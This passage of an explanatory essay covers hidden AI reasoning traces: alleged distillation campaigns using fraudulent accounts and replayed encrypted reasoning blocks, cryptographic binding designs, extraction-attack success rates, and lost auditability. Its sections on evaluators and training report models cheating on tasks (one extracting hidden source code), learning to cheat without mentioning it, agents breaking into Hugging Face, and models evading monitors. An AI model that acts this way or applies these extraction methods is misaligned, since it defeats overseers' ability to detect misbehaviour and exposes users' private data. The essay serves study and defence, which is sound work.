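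Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to requests, and information from other firms. The details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

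In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts over ten days. Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot saved Claude's encrypted reasoning and got Claude to turn it back into readable traces in new sessions. Tom's Hardware summarises Anthropic's report in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

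The Russian technology magazine Хакер, in *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026), adds that the customers believed they were talking to Moonshot's model, Kimi, and that Moonshot kept some of the conversations for training. If this is true, it was a privacy failure as well as a way of copying Claude. A clinic that used Kimi would have sent Ana's details to a company it had no contract with, and Moonshot could have used them for training.

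OpenAI's own account, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published at the end of September, describes an effort in July to get models to reproduce their hidden reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that the activity started at a low level on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. OpenAI then found related activity by more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

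One of the operators' methods was to replay encrypted reasoning blocks, the technique that Panfilov and colleagues made public in August. The operators didn't break any encryption. OpenAI says it is unclear whether one group was behind all the activity, but it attributes a core cluster to people associated with Moonshot.

That is narrower than accusing Moonshot of running the whole campaign. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI also didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot, which models they targeted or how often they succeeded. The number of requests is tiny compared with Anthropic's figures, but Zhang and colleagues needed only 10,000 examples to train a student model, so even a few thousand complete traces could be useful.

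### What outsiders can check

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation to copy Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its Kimi K3 model through distillation. OpenAI president Greg Brockman thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had also copied OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware.

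Further allegations followed in October. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* cites a report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that both companies relied heavily on Astra's outputs to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek, Moonshot and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

Nobody outside the companies can confirm much of this. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that no one has independently published server logs, account records or training data. Similar outputs don't prove copying, since two models can learn the same phrases from the same public text. Even perfect logs would show only that someone collected Claude's answers. To show that a particular model learned from them, an investigator would need that model's training data or a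 mark that survived training.

The accounts support each other to some extent. Just Security treats OpenAI's statement to a US House committee as corroboration of Anthropic's findings. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs and had used disguised third-party routes to get around OpenAI's restrictions. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, competes with DeepSeek and so has an interest in the matter, which means its statement is not independent confirmation.

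The Stack's *Stolen valor* comes closer to outside evidence. It reports that the August research on replayed reasoning suggested Moonshot may have found a way to take reasoning from leading US models, and also implicated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This does not establish how either company trained its models.

The general practice is much easier to confirm. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and The Straits Times published the results in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The documents describe researchers using US models to answer questions and write code, and companies building software to automate this and train smaller domestic models on the output. They establish that distillation from US models is common in China, but not that the fraudulent accounts belonged to the companies that Anthropic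 and OpenAI named.

Providers' claims of success are just as hard to check. In October, Anthropic said new measures had cut the data distillers collected from its models by about 90% to 99%, but it can count only the collection it detects. IBTimes UK also reports unnamed sources' claims that the restrictions pushed Chinese companies towards OpenAI, so some of the copying may have moved rather than stopped.

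### Is distillation theft?

US officials and AI companies often call these campaigns theft, but their legal status is less clear. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that the conduct OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had complained of was a breach of their terms of service, which is a contractual violation. Reuters states that distillation is not illegal. OpenAI's agreement generally prohibits customers from using its outputs to build competing models, but breaching that agreement is not necessarily theft.

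Distillation is also an ordinary technique. Companies use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI offers business customers tools for it. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, condemned covert copying on an industrial scale but called legitimate distillation vital in the same statement. When US officials raised the matter in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

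The case against calling distillation theft is strongest for visible answers. The provider chose to sell them, still has its model afterwards, and objects mainly to what the buyer did next. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, separates authorised distillation from the adversarial kind, which often involves covert or indirect access. Using fake accounts and evading regional bans adds deception, and possibly fraud, but those are objections to how someone got access. Companies also argue that a copy can have the original's skills without its safeguards, which is a reason to restrict distillation whether or not it is theft.

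The case is weaker for hidden traces, because a provider that encrypts its reasoning has plainly not agreed to sell it. Someone who replays an encrypted block to read it is bypassing a technical barrier as well as breaking a contract. If the block came from the clinic's assistant, Ana would have the best claim to have lost something.

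## How can a reasoning channel be protected, and what does each design guarantee?

A model that calls tools needs its earlier reasoning in later requests. Between requests, the provider can give the reasoning trace to the developer as plain text or in encrypted form, keep it on its own servers, or delete it and have the model reason again. It can also show a summary in each case. The choice determines who can read about Ana's epilepsy and what a thief would find in the clinic's logs.

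### Five designs

The simplest design returns the raw trace, as gpt-oss does, so the developer and whoever runs the model both hold the plaintext. If the clinic runs the model on its own computers, no outside company sees the trace, which no hosted service can offer. The clinic also decides how long to keep the text and can continue a conversation at any time. But anyone who steals its logs can read the full trace. OpenAI's response format for gpt-oss has separate fields for the trace and a summary, so a developer can show users the summary and keep the trace for its own checks.

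A provider that shows people a summary still has to keep the full reasoning trace somewhere, because the model needs it to continue. When a developer sends back a block with no summary, Anthropic rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy and ignores any text the developer put in the summary's place. A thief with the clinic's logs would get the summary, and in the PasswordEval tests summaries often contained the password. Turning summaries off doesn't save money, since the developer pays for the full reasoning either way, but the answer starts to appear sooner.

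The provider can instead store the trace and return only an identifier, a random string that the developer's software sends with the next request. A thief can't use the identifier without access to the clinic's account, and the provider can invalidate it by deleting the stored trace. Panfilov and colleagues consider this a robust defence against replay and extraction, but warn that it needs more storage and makes the service considerably more complex. It also requires the provider to hold the plaintext for as long as the conversation might continue, which conflicts with a promise to retain nothing.

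OpenAI built its Responses API around this design. Goedecke, in *The whole point of OpenAI's Responses API is to help them hide*, argues that secrecy was the main reason. With OpenAI's older interface, developers had to send the whole conversation each time, but they couldn't include the model's reasoning because OpenAI never gave it to them. GPT-5 would therefore have seemed less capable in other companies' products than in ChatGPT. Goedecke objects to OpenAI promoting the new interface as simpler and faster, but not to the secrecy itself.

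With encrypted blocks, the developer stores the reasoning trace and the provider holds the key. The provider sees the plaintext whenever it processes a request, but it doesn't have to store the trace between requests. Someone who steals a block can't read it, but can tell roughly how long the reasoning is unless the provider pads it. Whether they can get the block decrypted depends on how tightly the provider restricts its use. The design allows zero retention but doesn't guarantee it. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 require Anthropic to retain data for 30 days, and customers can't use them under zero retention without Anthropic's express permission.

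The last option is to delete the trace after each turn. The provider holds the plaintext only while the model is working, and the clinic's logs never contain the trace. Panfilov and colleagues note that several providers support this and that recent Qwen models have a setting for it. The gpt-oss format similarly drops old reasoning once the model has given a final answer. The drawback is that the model has to work things out again. If Ana asks for a different day, the assistant may have to reconsider which slots are long enough. A turn can also include many tool calls, and the provider has to keep the trace until the last one.

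Anthropic and Google document encrypted reasoning blocks, and Anthropic adds an optional summary. OpenAI stores the reasoning trace on its servers by default and returns an encrypted block to customers who can't allow storage.

### What binding adds to encryption

A valid authentication tag doesn't show that a block belongs in the request that contains it. Binding adds this by including details of the original request in the associated data, which the tag also covers:

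A = account ‖ conversation ‖ model ‖ H(system prompt, tools, earlier messages)

The symbol ‖ means joining the parts together. H is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character changes. When a block comes back, the server computes these four values from the new request and compares them with the ones in the block. If the sender edits the values in the block, the tag no longer matches.

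Suppose the assistant reasoned about Ana's epilepsy in a conversation on Monday, and the block from that conversation has leaked. Each field stops a different attempt to use it:

| Field | Replay it blocks | Honest use it also blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A stranger sends the block from his own account | The clinic moves an unfinished conversation to a new account |
| Conversation | Someone inserts the block into the brother's chat, which runs on the clinic's account | A developer copies a conversation to try two different continuations |
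| Model | Someone with the clinic's access key sends the block to a cheaper model that is easier to persuade | The clinic switches to a cheaper model for a simple question |
| Hash of earlier text | Someone keeps the conversation and the model but rewrites the system prompt so that it asks for the reasoning | The clinic corrects an old message or shortens a long history |

The clinic is the provider's customer, so the account belongs to the clinic. Ana and her brother both reach the model through that account, so binding a block to it doesn't keep one patient's reasoning from the other. The conversation field keeps their reasoning separate, provided the clinic's software never lets two callers share a conversation.

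The hash causes most of the problems for honest developers. Suppose the clinic's software puts the current time in the system prompt and updates it for every request. At 9:14 the model reasons about Ana's appointment, and the block stores a hash of the prompt containing "9:14". A minute later the prompt contains "9:15", so the hash no longer matches and the server rejects the block. A hash shows only that something changed, so the server can't distinguish a new time from a new instruction to reveal the diagnosis.

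Compaction fails for the same reason when a program summarises only the oldest messages and keeps the recent ones word for word. The model wrote the recent reasoning blocks when the full history was in place, so their hashes cover messages that the summary has replaced. Switching models changes the model field but not the hash. To allow some switches, a provider must keep a list of which models may read which blocks, and leave out models that are easily persuaded to reveal the reasoning.

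### A chain instead of a full history

Panfilov and colleagues suggest two versions of binding. The stricter one hashes the exact prompt and the whole preceding conversation into the tag, with the drawbacks just described. The appendix to their paper proposes a looser version that ties each block only to the account, the conversation and the block before it. In slightly simplified notation:

linkₙ₊₁ = H(account ‖ conversation ‖ H(reasoningₙ ‖ salt₂) ‖ salt₁)

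Here reasoningₙ is the text of block n, and the salts are extra values that make it harder to guess the text by hashing likely candidates. The provider puts the link in the associated data of block n + 1. The server can then check that the blocks belong together and are in the right order without needing every old message.

This allows for copied conversations, compaction and cheaper models. But the formula, as written, covers the reasoning but not the messages. A developer could keep all the blocks in order, rewrite the system prompt and ask the model to print its reasoning. Anthropic describes editing the text before a block as a common way to get Claude to reveal its reasoning, so the looser chain seems to lack the check that matters most against distillation.

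Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that someone who replays a whole conversation in order can still pass the check. They argue that the chain at least forces an attacker to obtain the entire session rather than one block. This helps somewhat if a single block leaks, but it helps little with published logs, because people usually publish complete sessions. The account field provides most of the protection for published logs. It is also the easiest to add, since the provider already knows which account is sending each request.

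The paper lists four properties that a chained design could have:

- The server can verify that one block came before another.
- The server can verify that nobody has removed a block in between.
- The provider searches published text for matches with decoded reasoning, so that it notices leaks.
- The server never accepts the same block twice.

Compaction conflicts with the second property because it removes blocks on purpose. The proposed solution is a Merkle tree, a standard way to fingerprint a list. The provider hashes each block, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one hash remains, called the root. With eight blocks, the server can check any one against the root using only three other hashes. The provider must store the root, or a few partial roots, to verify the blocks that survive compaction, but this is a tiny amount of data per conversation.

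The fourth property is hard to reconcile with how these services work. Each request normally repeats the whole conversation, so an honest developer sends the same block again each time a caller replies. A server that refused every repeat would break the assistant by the caller's third message. The provider would have to remember which blocks it has already accepted and distinguish a conversation that has grown from one that someone has copied.

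The paper also proposes simpler measures. The server that receives requests could reject blocks from other models, watch for accounts that submit the same block in unrelated conversations, and cancel individual blocks after a suspected attack. Providers should also use a new, unpredictable nonce for every block. This is especially important because customers appear to share one key, and with many common ciphers, repeating a nonce under the same key can reveal how two texts differ or help someone forge a tag.

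New bindings can't protect old blocks, which have no record of the account or conversation they belong to. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that providers retire every key from before the fix and refuse to decode anything encrypted with one. This would make all the published blocks useless, but also those in honest customers' paused sessions. To reduce the disruption to customers, providers could accept both formats for a limited period and re-encrypt old sessions for customers who can prove they own them. Attackers could still use the old blocks during that period unless the provider blocked the known attacks another way, so the period should be short.

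### Binding in Anthropic's API

Anthropic has introduced most of the stricter version. The check described in *Preserved thinking* also covers the order of the reasoning blocks, since each one records the block before it. The clinic's software would run into the check in cases like these, adapted from the list that Anthropic gives developers:

| Change between two requests | Later reasoning blocks |
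|---|---|
| Add the caller's next message at the end | Valid |
| Put the current time in the system prompt | Invalid |
| Add a tool for sending text messages to the main tool list | Invalid |
| Remove the oldest reasoning blocks | Valid |
| Remove a reasoning block from the middle | Invalid from that point on |
| Link to a room plan that has since changed | Invalid |
| Let Anthropic's server compact the conversation | Valid |

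The last row works because the server compares what the developer sends with what they sent before, ignoring its own edits. Developers can still compact conversations themselves if they start again from a single summary and leave out all the earlier reasoning. Anthropic says this works about as well as more complicated methods for most tasks. For other changes, it lets developers add a new system message partway through a conversation instead of rewriting the original. For example, the clinic's software could append "It is now 9:15" without changing the old prompt.

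If the text before a block has changed, the server returns an error by default. The developer can have it drop the affected blocks instead, and the model then continues without that reasoning. The two options are equally safe because the model doesn't see the reasoning in either case. Anthropic recommends dropping blocks only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of tokens the model writes. Deleting the trace after every turn would probably have a similar effect.

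By December 2026, the check on earlier text covered all accounts for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August for Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic started with new accounts because most distillation came from them. If the clinic opened its account in the spring and uses Opus 5.5, the check applies only if the clinic's developer turns it on.

A separate rule allows a block to be read only when the request comes from the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic lists this rule for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not for Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. The rule matters when logs are published, because a stranger who has the clinic's complete session can reproduce the earlier text exactly and add a request for the reasoning at the end. The check on earlier text would allow this. He would still have to persuade the model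 to reveal the reasoning, but the account rule would stop him before he could try.

Anthropic automatically links accounts that belong to the same organisation, so one department in a large hospital group could replay another's reasoning blocks. Relays such as OpenRouter may weaken the rule further. A provider that checks only the account would probably treat the reasoning blocks of all OpenRouter's customers as one customer's, as happened with their caches.

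### OpenAI's additional layers

Binding doesn't stop someone from persuading the model to repeat its reasoning in the original conversation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes further protection against this in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November 2026.

OpenAI trains its models to resist attempts to extract their reasoning, and runs classifiers on their inputs and outputs. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, explains that these classifiers also scan the arguments of tool calls before the developer's software receives them. The EchoCoT attack relied on those arguments. If someone edits an earlier message, OpenAI's server drops the reasoning that followed it. Anthropic returns an error by default, which is more disruptive, but a developer is less likely to overlook it.

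OpenAI tested the result with automated attackers that changed their approach according to how the target responded. OKdiario reports that it used six different models as attackers. The table shows the average success rates:

| What the attacker tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
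| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

OpenAI published the figures for earlier requests as its main result, and Asianet Newsable reports both pairs. The improvement is very large, and adaptive attackers are a better test than the fixed lists of requests that many studies of system prompts used. Even so, more than a month after blocking the replay attacks that Panfilov and colleagues reported, OpenAI released a flagship model from which its own attackers could originally extract earlier reasoning 54.0% of the time.

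How reassuring 0.9% is depends on what counts as an attempt. If it means a single request, and attempts succeed independently, an attacker who makes 100 of them has a good chance:

P(at least one success) = 1 − 0.991¹⁰⁰ ≈ 60%

At the 0.2% rate for earlier requests, the figure would be about 18%. If an attempt instead means a whole search with many requests, the protection is much stronger. Either way, an attacker who needs thousands of traces to train a model has a harder task than one who wants a single password. At these rates, collecting thousands of traces would take so many requests that OpenAI would probably notice and close the attacker's accounts.

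A company's test of its own safeguards can't show how well they would work against a method that its attackers never tried. OpenAI had just spent months studying real extraction campaigns, so the safeguards and the test may well reflect the same known methods. Both the model and the safeguards also differ in the comparison, so the results don't show how much the training, the classifiers or the rule about edited messages contributed. This matters to customers who stay on older models. According to OKdiario, OpenAI is adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra, but the 0.2% figure doesn't apply to that combination.

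The success rates also don't measure how often the safeguards interfere with legitimate work. For example, the clinic might give its assistant a tool for recording why it offered a particular slot, so that staff can deal with complaints. A good entry would resemble reasoning, so a classifier could block it. Anthropic's newer models may similarly refuse a request to include internal reasoning in an answer. Anthropic labels these refusals so that developers can recognise them, and advises reading the summary instead.

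### What the model can read, it can repeat

Even perfect encryption and binding can't hide the trace from the model, which has to read it. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that encrypted reasoning is at most "semi-hidden" unless the model completely resists persuasion. They advise users never to assume private information is safe in these blocks.

Suppose Ana's brother asks about her appointment, the assistant reasons about her epilepsy, and he then asks it to explain how it chose the slot. Every binding check correctly passes, because the request comes from the clinic's account, the conversation and the model are the same, and nobody has edited an earlier message. Only the model's training and the classifiers can now keep the diagnosis from him. Storing the trace on the provider's server wouldn't help, since the server would put the same text back into the context.

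Deleting the trace before he asks would help only if the diagnosis isn't elsewhere in the context. In the clinic's case, it is also in the note from memory. None of these designs controls what may appear in the answer, either. That requires rules about who may receive which information, such as those CaMeL enforces with tags.

### Logs and retention

Encrypted blocks in the clinic's logs need the same protection as readable medical records. A thief can copy them today and wait for a flaw like the ones researchers found in August and October. The clinic can't tell which blocks mention Ana, so it has to restrict access to all of them. It should also keep its access key out of the logs, because a thief with both the blocks and the key could send requests as the clinic and pass the account check.

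Deleting a patient's data is harder for the same reason. If Ana asks the clinic to erase her records, a search for her name will find the visible messages but miss the encrypted reasoning. The developer can prevent this by storing each reasoning block under its conversation and deleting the two together. The clinic also has to check how long the provider keeps its own copy, which may depend on the model. If the clinic has promised patients that nobody else stores their messages, the developer could break that promise by switching from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 for better answers.

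Zero retention is also a narrower guarantee than its name implies, because the provider keeps the key. If the provider destroyed the key, every copy of the block would become unreadable, including copies in stolen logs. But a provider that uses one key for everyone can't do this for a single clinic without cutting off all its other customers' conversations. Giving each customer a separate key would solve this, but the provider would have to manage many more keys.

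The advice to delete reasoning blocks before sharing a session also applies inside a company, and Panfilov and colleagues extend it to shared folders and code repositories. The developer should delete the blocks from a copy, because removing them from a live conversation can invalidate later blocks, and a model waiting for a tool result needs its reasoning to finish the task. Ordinary software, not the agent, should remove the blocks, because the agent might repeat the private details.

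If a clinic using a hosted model has promised patients that the provider stores nothing, and the provider offers a suitable model on those terms, an encrypted block with all four bindings is probably the best choice. Otherwise, storing the reasoning on the provider's server leaves less for a thief to find at the clinic. The table compares the designs, assuming that the provider checks the account before accepting an identifier.

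| Design | Thief with the developer's logs | Replay in another conversation | Caller who persuades the model | Intruder at the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Reads everything | Possible, as plain text | Can succeed | Reads traces during processing; no provider if the clinic runs the model |
| Summary only | Reads the summary | Depends on how the provider keeps the full trace | Can succeed | Depends on how the provider keeps the full trace |
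| Trace on the server, identifier returned | Gets an identifier that needs the clinic's account | Blocked from other accounts; within the account, only if the server ties the identifier to its conversation | Can succeed | Reads all stored traces |
| Encrypted block, not bound | Can try to have any compatible model decode it | Works | Can succeed | Reads traces during processing, or any block if he also has the key |
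| Encrypted block, fully bound | Gets unreadable text and its length | Blocked | Can succeed | Reads traces during processing, or any block if he also has the key |
| Trace deleted after each turn | Gets no trace | Nothing to replay | Can succeed only during the turn | Reads traces during processing |

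## What do users, auditors and developers lose when reasoning is hidden?

Suppose Ana's brother says he learned about her epilepsy from the clinic's assistant. Ana complains, and the clinic opens its log, which holds the visible conversation, the tool calls and the note from memory. If the assistant wrote "since Ana has epilepsy", the clinic can see that at once.

The log is much less useful for working out why it happened. The assistant may have assumed that a brother already knew, in which case the clinic needs better checks on who is calling. Or it may have followed an instruction planted in a referral letter, in which case the clinic needs to restrict what the assistant reads. The reasoning trace is the most direct evidence of which of these happened, and on a hosted model only the provider can read it.

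### What users get instead of the trace

Panfilov and colleagues object that a design that hides users' data from them but lets strangers extract it provides neither privacy nor security. Providers have since blocked the extraction, but users still can't see what a trace contains or how it affected the model's actions. The researchers want providers to at least tell users when personal information enters hidden reasoning, and to state exactly how the encryption protects it.

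Such a notice would help the clinic, which can't tell which of its encrypted blocks mention Ana. If each block had a label such as "health information", the developer could find and delete the right ones. But the software that assigned the labels could get some of them wrong.

For now, users mostly get a summary or nothing. A summary is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It can be unfaithful because it misdescribes the trace, or because it accurately describes a trace that leaves out what drove the answer.

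Panfilov and colleagues found a summary that appears to misdescribe the model's reasoning. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a geometry problem from AIME, an American maths competition. In Anthropic's summary, the model applies the law of cosines, notices two right-angled triangles and sets up coordinates. In the trace that the researchers decoded, the model first recognises the problem and states the correct answer, 60. It then tries to recall the problem's source, gets the year wrong, briefly considers 387 as the answer and works through the same triangles. Someone who read only the summary would think that the model had derived its answer, when it may have remembered it.

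The example is suggestive but not proven. The decoded text is a copy written by a weaker model, which could have recognised a well-known problem and added the answer itself. A remark that short would hardly change the token count the researchers used as a check. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI confirmed the attack methods were real, but this doesn't verify the wording of any particular trace. The paper prints only the beginning of each text, so the summary may mention the remembered answer later. The researchers say they saw a considerable number of unfaithful summaries, but they weren't looking for them and don't give a count.

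Summaries can also make reasoning look more orderly than it was. One GPT-5 trace that the researchers decoded consists of clipped, ungrammatical notes, though the model that copied the trace may have garbled some of it. The researchers saw such text more often from GPT models than from Claude or Gemini. A summary could turn these notes into smooth sentences, and the reader wouldn't know that the original was hard to follow.

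Outsiders can't easily check summaries because they would need the full trace to compare them with. An asimovaddendum post made this point when OpenAI's o3 was a leading model. At the time, Anthropic showed developers the full reasoning, and the post praised its policy as the most transparent. Anthropic now returns only summaries and encrypted blocks, so developers can no longer make the comparison on Claude. They could still test a summariser on gpt-oss traces, but that wouldn't show how well Anthropic's summariser works.

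Developers also lose early warning of mistakes. O’Shei argues that they need to read the trace because it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Without it, a developer may find out only after the agent has done something destructive. At the clinic, an assistant that has misread "cancel Thursday's appointment" as "cancel all of Thursday's appointments" might record the misreading in its trace several steps before it acts. Requiring staff to approve bulk cancellations would stop this mistake without anyone reading the trace, but the developer has to think of that rule in advance, and a trace can reveal mistakes nobody expected.

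### Outside evaluators depend on the provider

METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and several providers have let it read raw traces. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reports that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of cheating.

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol and its raw trace. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

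METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though it considers neither figure robust. An evaluator who missed the cheating could have overestimated the time horizon more than twentyfold. METR doesn't report how much of the cheating it could have found from the model's actions alone.

OpenAI required METR to sign a non-disclosure agreement and to have OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve the published account. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

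An earlier exercise gave METR more independence. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models and to raw traces, and none had the right to approve the public report. However, each company could remove details it didn't want published, and could withdraw without any announcement until it approved the release of its non-public information. METR acknowledges that it relies on good working relationships with the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

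This kind of access is becoming more regular. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, covering August to October 2026, and an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Traces also help investigators find out what went wrong. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated how a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who led the inquiry, said that it would have been much harder without reasoning transcripts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

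Of these examples, the Hugging Face inquiry is the closest to Ana's complaint, because it examined what particular agents had done and why. But OpenAI had strong reasons to open its records after its agents attacked another company, and it would have far less reason to do so for one clinic patient.

The law gives outsiders some ways to check AI systems, though few of them concern reasoning. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to log events automatically, and it will require the companies that supply or use those systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Such a log could show that the assistant opened Ana's file and replied to her brother, but contain none of the assistant's reasoning. An appointment assistant also may not count as high-risk. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and request access to them.

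The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models is more specific. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree, with some exceptions, to give independent evaluators access to the traces of their most capable models. California's SB 53 requires large providers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how far they involved outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to involve any. If the clinic is in the EU, Ana can also ask it for the personal data it holds about her, but the clinic can't look for that data in blocks it can't read.

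### Training can spoil the evidence

Providers can read every trace, but they also train the models that write them. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, and credited OpenAI with not training the model against its trace. If later models appeared much better behaved, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator couldn't tell from the traces alone, and would also need to know how the provider had trained the model.

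The problem is easiest to see with privacy. Suppose a provider wants to keep diagnoses out of traces. During reinforcement learning, it could have a second model, the grader, read each trace and deduct points for private details:

reward = task score − λ × (number of private details the grader finds in the trace)

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The assistant can increase its reward by not using Ana's diagnosis when the task doesn't require it, which is what the provider wants. But it can also keep using the diagnosis without writing it down. The grader scores only the text, so it rewards both equally. The provider could end up with a trace that doesn't mention Ana's epilepsy from a model that still bases decisions on it, and the clinic would lose the record it needs to investigate her complaint. A penalty for harmful content carries the same risk.

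In a 2025 paper cited in the gpt-oss model card, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote its plan to cheat in its reasoning trace. When they penalised traces that revealed such plans, the model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

That July, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several competing laboratories and outside institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which describes the readable trace as a new and fragile opportunity for safety. They asked providers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* similarly warns that changes in training, data or scale could erode monitorability.

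Researchers had few ways to measure monitorability, so *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, proposed a score based on several kinds of test. One kind changes something in the model's situation and checks whether a monitor can tell from the trace that the change affected the model's behaviour.

### The traces that OpenAI graded by accident

OpenAI soon had a use for this score. In May 2026, it disclosed that graders had been able to read traces during the training of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found the mistake with new software that searches training runs for such graders. OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the evidence for this, which came from three sources:

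- Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the trace.
- The monitorability score stayed about the same over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately exposed traces to grading and found that this didn't change the properties it tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model.

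Redwood mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra concern that the discovery would otherwise have caused. It doubts that the first comparison could detect a small effect, though. Two graders that can't see the trace might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ, so an effect on 1% of scores could go unnoticed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts, and Redwood guesses that the whole run may have covered ten trillion tokens. The amount of text whose score depended on the trace could then be as high as:

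0.01 × 0.015 × 10 trillion = 1.5 billion tokens

Redwood considers it plausible that this is more training than almost any published study of the problem has used.

The monitorability score could also miss the loss of rare but important remarks. If a model mentions a desire for power in one trace in a thousand, and the grader marks down only those traces, the model could learn to leave out these remarks while the rest of its reasoning and its monitorability score stayed the same. Redwood estimates a roughly 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the scenario unlikely but couldn't share their reasons.

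Even then, the trace would probably reveal a harmful action the model was planning, but it would no longer provide early evidence that the model had bad goals.

Anthropic made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that graders could read the traces in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. In it, Redwood also applauded OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later searched its own records and found that it hadn't. Well-informed outsiders therefore couldn't tell how a provider had trained its models, even when they had seen examples of the reasoning.

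Redwood also warns against focusing only on graders that read traces. Training on the visible answer can change the reasoning too, and a new model that learns from an older model's output may pick up that model's habits. Either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

Some training that changes the trace seems to do little harm. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested methods that teach models to reason more briefly. Faithfulness mostly fell, mainly because final answers became less consistent, but monitorability was mostly preserved. Some methods shortened the trace by 40% to 65% without reducing faithfulness. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to pass the information behind its answer through the trace, instead of going straight from the prompt to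 the answer. It presents this as a promising way to make traces more faithful and easier to monitor.

Shorter traces may also help privacy, since *Leaky Thoughts* found more private data in traces when models reasoned for longer. Training models to reason more briefly might therefore be safer than penalising particular words, but this would need testing on private data.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The trend continued in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He adds that monitors can still catch certain sabotage attempts when they see both the reasoning trace and the model's actions, but he expects that monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. If he is right,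 access to the traces would help users and auditors less than it would have a year earlier.

### Who should be able to read traces?

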